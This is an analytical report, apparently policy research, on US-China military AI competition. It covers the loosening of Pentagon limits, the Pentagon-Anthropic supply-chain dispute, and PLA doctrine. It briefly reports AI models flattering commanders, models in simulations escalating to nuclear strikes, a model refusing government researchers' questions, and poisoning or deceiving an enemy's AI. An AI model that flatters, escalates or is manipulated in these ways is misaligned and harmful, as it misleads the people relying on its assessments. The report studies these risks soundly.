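In a trust dilemma, a wrong guess about the rival can start a race that neither side wants. In the earlier game, accidents lower every rusher's payoff by 1.2. If being left behind is also so bad that a lone tester gets 0, a state does better to test when its rival tests (3 against 2.8) and to rush when its rival rushes (0.8 against 0). It should therefore rush if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to rush, and test otherwise. One alarming intelligence report could raise its estimate from 10 to 30 percent. If the rival sees it rushing and does the same, the report will seem to have been right.

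Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American project in the Second World War. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the Americans would believe they were too far behind and give up. Instead they built faster, because the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4.

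Misjudgement explains only part of that build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that the missile gap was not real. By then it had programmes under way and other reasons to continue them. The episode also shows how fear leads a state to build more weapons, but it doesn't show that fear leads a state to test them less.

Underestimating a rival can also lead a country to rush later. American officials gave their satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. They then hurried, and their first attempt failed in December before a second launch reached orbit in January.

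Military AI is harder to assess than missiles. Satellites can photograph a silo, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI capability is hard to count and that existing measures are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 trailed American models, for example, ranged from two to eight months. A Chinese analyst who took the reports of 1.5 million daily GenAI.mil users at face value would overestimate how much the Pentagon relies on it.

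Secrecy adds to the problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's progress only when they release products. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. The delay may be longer for militaries, which might never reveal a classified system.

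American officials may also be misjudging China's aims. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. But some Chinese companies do have that goal. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba, whose head announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's ambition is weak evidence of what the Chinese state or the PLA intends, but a worried government may not wait for better evidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not doing so now.

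Close following makes such mistakes less harmful. If a lone tester in the last game can follow closely and get 2.5 instead of 0, testing is the better choice however likely the rival is to rush. A state in that position can overestimate its rival and still make the better choice, provided it is right about its own ability to catch up.

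## How has competition changed the limits on military AI in the United States?

A government that fears falling behind can loosen its own rules, and the United States has loosened several since early 2025. Most were policies rather than laws, so a new administration could change them with little more than a signature.

### The rules before 2025

The oldest of these policies is Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive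 has never banned them. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon. For a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, it may be enough for a sailor to turn the system on and watch it.

In February 2020 the Pentagon added five ethical principles, which required its use of AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), wrote the principles into weapons policy. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 and gained an approval flowchart and a working group, but that it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

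President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 followed in October 2024. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster, but its accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

The directive applies to weapons, and software that proposes targets to a person, including generative AI, is not usually considered one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Without that change, a decision-support system can influence thousands of strikes without the review that a new autonomous drone would need.

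Even where the rules applied, officials did not always follow them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed one official from each of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the 2021 tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches the tenets received permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the old limits probably restrained the Pentagon less than their wording suggests, so removing them may also change less than critics fear.

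### Fewer testers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. His order reduced the office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant work.

The office mostly oversees large weapons programmes, so the cut probably affected aircraft and missiles more than chatbots. But it had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems in December 2024, and it now has fewer people to make sure that programmes follow the manual. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the GAO made 13 recommendations for better testing policies, partly so that troops would get new weapons sooner.

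### Waivers, wartime risk and "any lawful use"

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, in which he argued that speed wins, also changed who can set limits and how officials should weigh risks. The Department of War listed test and evaluation as a "blocker", alongside contracting, hiring and security approvals. The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, can waive requirements not set by law. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, but read literally, it lets the board waive the directive's review steps. The board cannot waive the law of war or an act of Congress.

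The memorandum also tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war", which can reverse a decision. For the drone-spotting tool described earlier, six more months of testing during a war would lead to 12 deaths but prevent an average of 5 by removing a possible fault, so the military should deploy the tool now. In peacetime, the delay would cause no deaths because nobody is attacking. If the fault could still kill people, for instance by making the tool mistake an airliner for a drone, the military should wait. An official who has to act as if there is a war will deploy the tool anyway. Early deployment would make sense only if the chance of being at war throughout those six months were above 42 percent. Seven weeks after Hegseth signed the memorandum, the United States was at war with Iran, so officials no longer had to pretend there was a war when judging the risks of tools in use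 there.

In a third provision, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. AI companies publish usage policies that forbid certain uses of their models, and these normally bind customers by contract. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the required language would conflict with common commercial safety rules.

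A clause allowing "lawful" uses is a looser limit than it sounds, because no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons and the main restriction on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that accepts the clause therefore relies partly on limits its customer controls.

### Doctrine and the president's memorandum

In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a person initiates each action. The doctrine says the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines for such systems, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg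 that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the new chapter is about future systems.

On 5 June, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance", apparently including the framework's list of banned uses. The new memorandum keeps some limits. It forbids unlawful surveillance, holds commanders responsible for how they use AI, and calls for rigorous testing. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it neither names an office to ensure that systems are reliable nor directs any money to that work.

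It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how he would limit the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

| Limit | Kind of rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
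| Law of war | Treaties and statutes | In force |
| Committee on advanced AI and standard assessment of models | Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | In force |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | 2023 version apparently in force, rewrite overdue |
| 2020 principles and 2021 tenets | Pentagon policy | Apparently in force, unevenly followed |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | Presidential policy | Rescinded in June 2026 |
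| Companies' usage policies | Contract | Giving way to "any lawful use" |
| Human approval of safety-critical code written by AI | Pentagon policy | New in September 2026 |

The second row comes from a summary by LawAI, a legal research institute. The last row shows that the Pentagon still adds limits when it sees a practical need. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that treats AI-written code as unverified and makes developers responsible for any faults in it.

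### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude was the first large model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic was the first company to face the new contract terms in earnest. According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting, the company began with 25 pages of restrictions and cut them to two. The military could not use Claude for domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's capacity for mass surveillance. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports Hegseth's position that the company must allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful.

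Talks collapsed in late February. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The formal determination, which he signed on 3 March, let the Pentagon bar its contractors as well as its own staff from using Anthropic's products in military work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. By OpenAI's account, the contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and also ruled out directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic had sought similar limits but wanted prohibitions that did not depend on existing rules, while OpenAI largely tied its limits to those rules. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they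 stood at signing, which could preserve its limits if the Pentagon later loosened Directive 3000.09. By 1 May the Pentagon had increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation made under the first statute. She found that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

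On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. It also held that the second statute does not require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

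The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This part of the reasoning could apply to all of Anthropic's competitors, since they also train and update their own models.

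The Pentagon has not applied the ban consistently. In mid-July the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately, though the litigation could change this. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, has kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model. It uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

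The dispute was still open in early December. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse argued that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The same day, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities".

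### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that it needs AI it can rely on in a crisis. Michael said in February that the military might get used to a company's model and then find in an emergency that it could not use it. Officials add that, unlike Anthropic, the president is elected and answers for the armed forces. NSPM-11 turns this reasoning into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. It also orders them, where the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but permits exceptions of up to a year.

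It is hard to dispute that a commander needs to know before a battle what the software will refuse to do, or that a company's employees are badly placed to interpret its terms during combat. But the argument supports buying from another company more strongly than it supports punishing this one. Once eight suppliers had clearance, a military refused by one of them would have lost only whatever advantage that company's model had over the best alternative.

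It is also unclear how much the two conditions would have restricted the military. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, so the condition on autonomous weapons would have blocked little of what it does now. But Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would exclude a large part of military work. That does not match accounts that only two conditions remained, and he may have meant the company's standard terms or an earlier draft.

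Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their view that Hegseth decided first and found reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. A smaller company might not be able to take the same risk.

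Congress could settle much of the argument by writing the two conditions into law. They would then bind every supplier, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, and "any lawful use" would exclude the uses Anthropic objects to. Legislation would also answer the complaint that nobody elected the people setting the limits. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons this summer (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the annual defence bill still faced an uncertain future, after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January.

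### "Unilateral disarmament"

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow improvements to their models' capabilities. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also backed a slowdown, to give researchers and regulators time to develop better safeguards. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, replied on 23 September, hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in the United States. He acknowledged the technology's risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk.

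The phrase makes sense if slowing down would let China overtake the United States and if only the United States would slow down. The first assumption is plausible for the models themselves, because a one-year pause by the United States alone would erase its lead of about half a year. The second does not fit everyone Stanley was answering. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that same day to pause advanced AI development, wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause.

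The comparison with disarmament also fits limits on use poorly, because a military that tests a targeting tool for another month, or keeps a person in charge of each strike, still has the tool. Such a limit slows the military down and might lose it some battles, but officials have not published an estimate of either effect. NSPM-11 asserts that rivals use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and gives no evidence. Critics are right that officials have asserted that there is a military race more than they have shown it. The evidence for a close contest mostly concerns commercial models, though secrecy may hide better evidence about their military use.

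A recently departed senior official used nearly the same words to make the opposite point about Anthropic, telling The New York Times that giving up Mythos completely would be similar to "unilateral disarmament". NSA officials also argued that finding and fixing flaws in military systems would be much harder without Mythos. If an American lead in AI is as valuable as the Pentagon says, the country gives up a lot by excluding one of its leading developers to enforce a contract term.

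### How much of this did China cause?

Competition is a common justification for these changes, but officials would probably cite China even for changes they wanted anyway, so timing is better evidence of the cause. Washington already treated China as its main military rival when the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020. In 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a few months later the Pentagon added the principles to Directive 3000.09. Most of the loosening came after the change of administration in January 2025. The rivalry lasted throughout, so it cannot explain the change of direction by itself. But it also intensified, and DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same month that Trump took office, so timing alone can't completely separate the effect of competition from that of the new administration.

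The targeting doctrine is the clearest case of competitive pressure, because it cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason the military may need full autonomy. However, a Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revision to a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. The 30-day rule and the waivers also fit the competitive explanation, though complaints about slow Pentagon purchasing are much older than generative AI.

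Other changes have mainly domestic causes. Hegseth justified the cut to the testing office by citing redundant work. His memorandum bans models with ideological "tuning" in the same paragraph that demands "any lawful use", and links the ban to his campaign against diversity programmes. The action against Anthropic is the hardest to attribute to China. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to punish the company, while the appeals court accepted that officials reasonably feared unreliable software. Neither explanation depends on China's actions, and the government gave up a supplier that the NSA considers important for competing with China.

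Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the command as part of an effort to adopt cheap drones in large numbers. That idea owes at least as much to recent wars as to Chinese AI. The command's organisers plan to propose a commander by 7 January. They have told senior officials that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

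If domestic politics removed most of the limits, it can also restore them without any concession from Beijing. Democrats have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracting when they take over Congress, and a later president could reissue Biden's memorandum in a day. Competition would make restoring the limits harder, because opponents could argue that each restored limit helps China. The testing office would take longest to recover, since it would have to find and train about 50 specialists.

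## What restrains China's military, and does American speed weaken it?

The Pentagon publishes many of its limits on AI, which lets outsiders follow how they change. China publishes much less about how the PLA controls its AI, so the evidence comes mostly from military newspapers and journals, official statements, and the foreign analysts who read them.

### Why did PLA writers hesitate in 2023?

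The Chinese articles that Baughman studied raised practical doubts about generative AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few combat records for a model to learn from. Someone also has to label the data it has, for example by marking which radar tracks were fighters and which were airliners, and a model trained on bad labels learns the mistakes. Nobody can fully trace how a language model reaches its answer, so a commander cannot easily tell when to distrust it. An enemy might have poisoned its training data. The writers therefore wanted people to stay in control.

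American engineers share most of these worries, but Baughman added a political one. The Communist Party will not accept a model that might speak against it, and developers can hardly guarantee that a language model never will. Foreign models looked even worse in this respect. ChinaTalk's *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!* translates an April 2023 article by two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, who wrote that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's training data was in Chinese. They warned that its developers' political stance would influence its users.

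Haver warns that models built to fit Party ideology could make the PLA's intelligence less objective. For example, a model that had learned to describe people in Taiwan as eager for unification would be a poor guide to how hard they would resist an invasion.

Baughman judged that the PLA would not move first until it fully trusted the technology, but some of its units may have moved sooner. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that China's first military language model appeared in 2023 and that PLA units already use it to speed up decisions. Outsiders cannot easily check how many units use the model or what they use it for.

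### What changed after DeepSeek and the Iran war?

DeepSeek's R1 model eased the political problem in January 2025. The PLA could now run a strong model from a Chinese company, subject to Chinese censorship, on its own computers. In the six months to October, dozens of procurement documents called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. But R1 did not give the PLA combat data or make a model's reasoning easier to check.

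The Iran war gave advocates of speed a new argument. On 23 April 2026, a commentator in PLA Daily, the official military newspaper, called AI-driven warfare a "turning point". The commentator said the campaign was the first to use AI throughout an operation, from intelligence to damage assessment, and urged the PLA to integrate the technology faster. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu, 2026) adds that the commentator kept the principle of a "human-in-the-loop" and proposed "anti-AI" methods for disrupting an enemy's targeting.

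Senior figures have since pushed in the same direction. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo on 30 July that the PLA should make more use of unmanned intelligent technologies. In August, Bloomberg reported on an article in a leading military journal by Major General Zhu, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. According to a Ukrainian version of the report, InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), Zhu wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. His position goes further than PLA Daily usually does. A second article in the same issue of the journal proposed that people and machines make decisions together.

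Doubts have continued alongside this enthusiasm, and some have become more specific. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when they are plainly wrong. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper was concerned a model could confirm a commander's existing choice by distorting its assessment and ignoring alternatives. The warning concerned generative AI tools that the PLA was already adopting quickly for command, intelligence and wargaming.

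In the July speech, Xi also differed from Hegseth on testing, calling for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" and better supervision of major projects, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). No public Chinese document accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. That is only weak evidence that the PLA tests more carefully, because it could secretly waive its own rules.

### Does Party control slow the PLA down?

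The Party's control over the armed forces could either slow or encourage the use of AI in military decisions. It might slow it because the leadership will not hand authority to a machine it cannot fully control. But leaders who distrust their own officers might welcome a machine as an alternative to them.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as important but distant. The obstacles they list include political risk, bias, unreliable systems, and shortages of trustworthy data and talent. Yet Nouwens thinks continuing corruption among senior officers could prompt China's leaders to seek AI command tools as protection against disloyalty.

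The Georgetown researchers who studied the PLA's purchasing lean towards the second view. They worry that the PLA will be tempted to use AI in place of inexperienced officers, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, a summary of their March 2026 article.

Since then, the shortage of experienced officers has become more obvious. By August 2026, investigations and dismissals had removed five of the six officers Xi appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders. Lim suggests Xi may be betting on AI to make up for the damage.

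Lim, a professor of international relations, also searched more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, and found almost no support for replacing commanders with AI. The newspaper insists that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligent warfare or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
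| Say the human commander has final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Link AI to the quality of its data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

Most of the increase in the second row comes from PLA Daily writing more about the subject, since articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. But mentions of the principle grew at least as fast as that coverage. As Lim points out, PLA Daily shows what the institution is willing to endorse, not what its officers privately believe.

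The two views are easier to reconcile if the Party's concern for control leads it to treat AI tools differently. It might embrace software that strengthens its control by showing central headquarters what every unit is doing, but resist agents that weaken it by letting junior officers act without asking. This is an inference, and there is too little public evidence to confirm it. If it is correct, the PLA would gain less from AI in a war that cut its communications and forced junior officers to decide for themselves.

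Central tools have their own weakness, because they depend on what subordinates report. Suppose ten brigades each have 100 vehicles, of which 70 work, but their frightened commanders report 90. Planning software will count 900 working vehicles and may propose an operation that needs 850, when only 700 can move. A better model given the same reports would make the same mistake. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to false reports.

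China's leaders know about false reporting. At the end of 2025, the commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "fabricated training results". PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from 6 in all of 2025. Yet Lim found no article connecting officers' fear of the purges with the quality of the data that AI would use. The editors may not see the connection or may be unable to print it. Either way, the PLA cannot openly debate one of the main reasons to distrust its own systems.

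### What do Chinese writers say about escalation?

In January 2025, PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article by two scholars at the PLA's National Defense University (Rong and Hu, 2025). Hu Xiaofeng designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could reduce miscalculation by providing better intelligence, but they think it could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence, and each side then has reason to fear the other's preparations.

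Their worry about premature deployment is especially relevant to a follower. They expect technology gaps between countries to make it likely that someone will field immature AI weapons. They also think limited practical experience makes it easy to overestimate an adversary. As evidence that models can escalate, they cite the 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues, in which models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks". They do not mention that those attacks were rare for the ordinary commercial models.

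Rong and Hu's conclusion shows why such concerns may not produce restraint. They want AI to remain under human control, but their immediate priorities include guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary using AI. They describe a security dilemma and then recommend preparing for it, as an American strategist might. The article's translator found no follow-up by PLA writers, who turned to more practical matters such as using DeepSeek and connecting sensors to commanders.

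Another risk comes from systems that rely on public information. The Georgetown researchers warn that each side could flood social media with false signals or disrupt commercial satellite images to deceive the other's AI. A government that meant only to hide an exercise might cause its rival's software to warn falsely of an attack.

### How far do official statements bind the PLA?

China's official position is that people must control weapons. On 11 March 2026, responding to reports about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies, the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that giving algorithms power over life and death risked "technological runaway" and could lead to the world of the film *The Terminator*. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* also quotes his objection to using a lead in AI to "pursue absolute military dominance", a rule that would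 restrict China little because it does not have such a lead.

Officials have repeated the message since. At a Beijing forum in September, Defence Minister Dong Jun urged countries to strengthen their control of AI (Vedomosti's *Министр обороны Китая призвал страны усилить контроль над ИИ* (2026)). Eight days later, when a journalist asked about American military AI, Jiang said weapons must always remain under human control and within international rules (Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026)).

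These statements are useful in diplomacy. Global Times' *AI’s unbound sprint demands governance with purpose*, a state-media commentary, contrasts China's principles with the Pentagon's strategy and the Minab school strike. On 17 July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" and offered developing countries 5,000 training places (Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026)). Thirteen days later, he asked the PLA to use more intelligent technology. The speeches can be consistent, since a military can expand its use of AI while keeping it under control. But UDN's *新聞眼／身為AI大國 陸如何合理運用AI全球都在看*, a commentary in a Taiwanese newspaper, says China has yet to prove its claim to the moral high ground.

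Outsiders have little they could use to hold China to its word. China has no known public counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Global Times cites the country's domestic AI rules as proof that it acts responsibly, but the measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, not the PLA's own systems. China's draft priorities for 2026 to 2030 include preparing faster for unmanned and intelligent warfare (Yoon, 2026, *중국, 자국군 ‘지능화’하면서 美 AI 경고…사드 이전에 ‘반색’*).

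Still, the principle is meant for the officers who would have to follow it as well as for foreigners, because PLA Daily has repeated it in Chinese for years. Its main weakness is that it forbids little. A commander can keep final authority and still approve whatever the software proposes, as the Minab strike showed on the American side. If CW Pakistan is right that PLA officers tend to avoid taking responsibility for decisions, they may find it safer to accept the software's advice than to overrule it.

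### Does each side read the other correctly?

PLA writers cite American programmes much as American officials cite China. *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* (Li and Ji, 2026), an October article in PLA Daily, opens with a US Air Force planning experiment, then describes GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's project on AI agents. Li and Ji conclude that the PLA must closely follow the trend in military AI. This resembles Baughman's "close follower", though following a trend need not mean letting the Americans go first. They also warn that the speed of algorithms that judge the results of a strike makes errors more harmful, and they want human reviewers and a traceable chain of responsibility.

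Each side also treats the other's argument as a pretext. In 2023 the CIA's head of AI cited work by China and other competitors as a reason to adopt the technology. Wang Wenbo, a columnist for one of the PLA's media brands, called this a "perfect excuse". Later in the column, which ChinaTalk translated, Wang recalled Japan's 1937 invasion and argued that countries that fall behind in technology get "beaten".

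Each side also sees the other's companies as tied to the state. In *상업 AI 끌어들인 중동전쟁… 속도전 나서는 中*, Park cites a data strategist who says that Beijing regards American AI companies as closely tied to the US defence system and therefore wants its own technology more urgently. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report, says that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between the state, the military and private firms. Both views contain some truth, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that an American company can refuse its government's terms. DeepSeek publishes its models, so the PLA's use of them does not by itself prove that the company is helping.

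Claims can also become more alarming as they are repeated. Global Times describes more than 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil, processing live data around the clock. A UDN commentary says the US military has deployed 100,000 agents on the battlefield in Iran. Staff use GenAI.mil largely for office work, so most of those agents are probably helping with documents. A Chinese planner who believed the battlefield claim would think the American lead was much larger than the evidence supports.

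In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more ordinary goal, and Rong and Hu's translator argues that some American claims about Beijing's ambitions rest on this ambiguity. Rong and Hu did mean human-level AI, since they used the English abbreviation. Outsiders can see little of China's defence sector, but at least some influential PLA thinkers take human-level AI seriously.

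An account of conversations with retired Chinese military leaders (CNAS, 2022) concluded that neither side trusted the other on the risks of AI. PLA writing contradicts the White House's claim that rivals neglect human oversight, at least in doctrine, but nobody outside China can say how closely the PLA follows that doctrine.

### Is the PLA unwilling or unable?

A military that lacks good data or enough chips may look restrained when it is unable to go faster. One test is to ask what the PLA would do if the obstacle disappeared. With plentiful combat data and reliable models, it would probably use AI much more widely, since its leaders already want it to. The shortages of data, chips and trained people are therefore limits on ability. The Party's refusal to accept a disloyal model is a choice that better technology would not remove, though the Party would give up less by refusing if models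 were more obedient. The rule that commanders keep final authority is also a choice, at least on paper.

American speed cannot have started the PLA's drive for AI. In 2017, Xi told the PLA to adopt AI faster, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, and most of the growth in PLA Daily's coverage came before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy. But the April commentary shows that American use of AI in war has strengthened the case for hurrying. On 24 October, PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) began with Friedrich Engels's claim that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. Officers who believe this would expect caution only to delay the change.

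An American success gives Chinese officers a reason to relax the limits the PLA has chosen, but this pressure does little to overcome the limits on the PLA's ability. The PLA can train its forces in simulations and use the results as data for a future "command brain", as Nouwens describes, but those results will reflect the simulation designers' assumptions about war. If the PLA drops its caution before it solves these problems, it will deploy systems that its own writers have given good reasons to distrust.

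## Can rivals agree on limits while they compete?

American and Chinese officials both say that people must stay in control of military AI, but neither government has signed a binding commitment to this. So far they have agreed on some statements of principle and a communication channel that may not be working yet. They and more than 100 other countries have also agreed to two more years of talks in Geneva.

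### What have the two powers promised?

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. Their statement covered only the final decision, so either country could still use a language model to summarise warnings of an attack for a leader with ten minutes to respond. A misleading summary could do as much harm as a machine with launch authority.

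The United States had tried a broader approach in February 2023, with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that does something unintended. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it is more relevant to generative AI than most later efforts. But it is voluntary, and China is not among the more than 50 countries that have endorsed it.

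Three international summits on responsible military AI have also produced voluntary documents.

| Summit | Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
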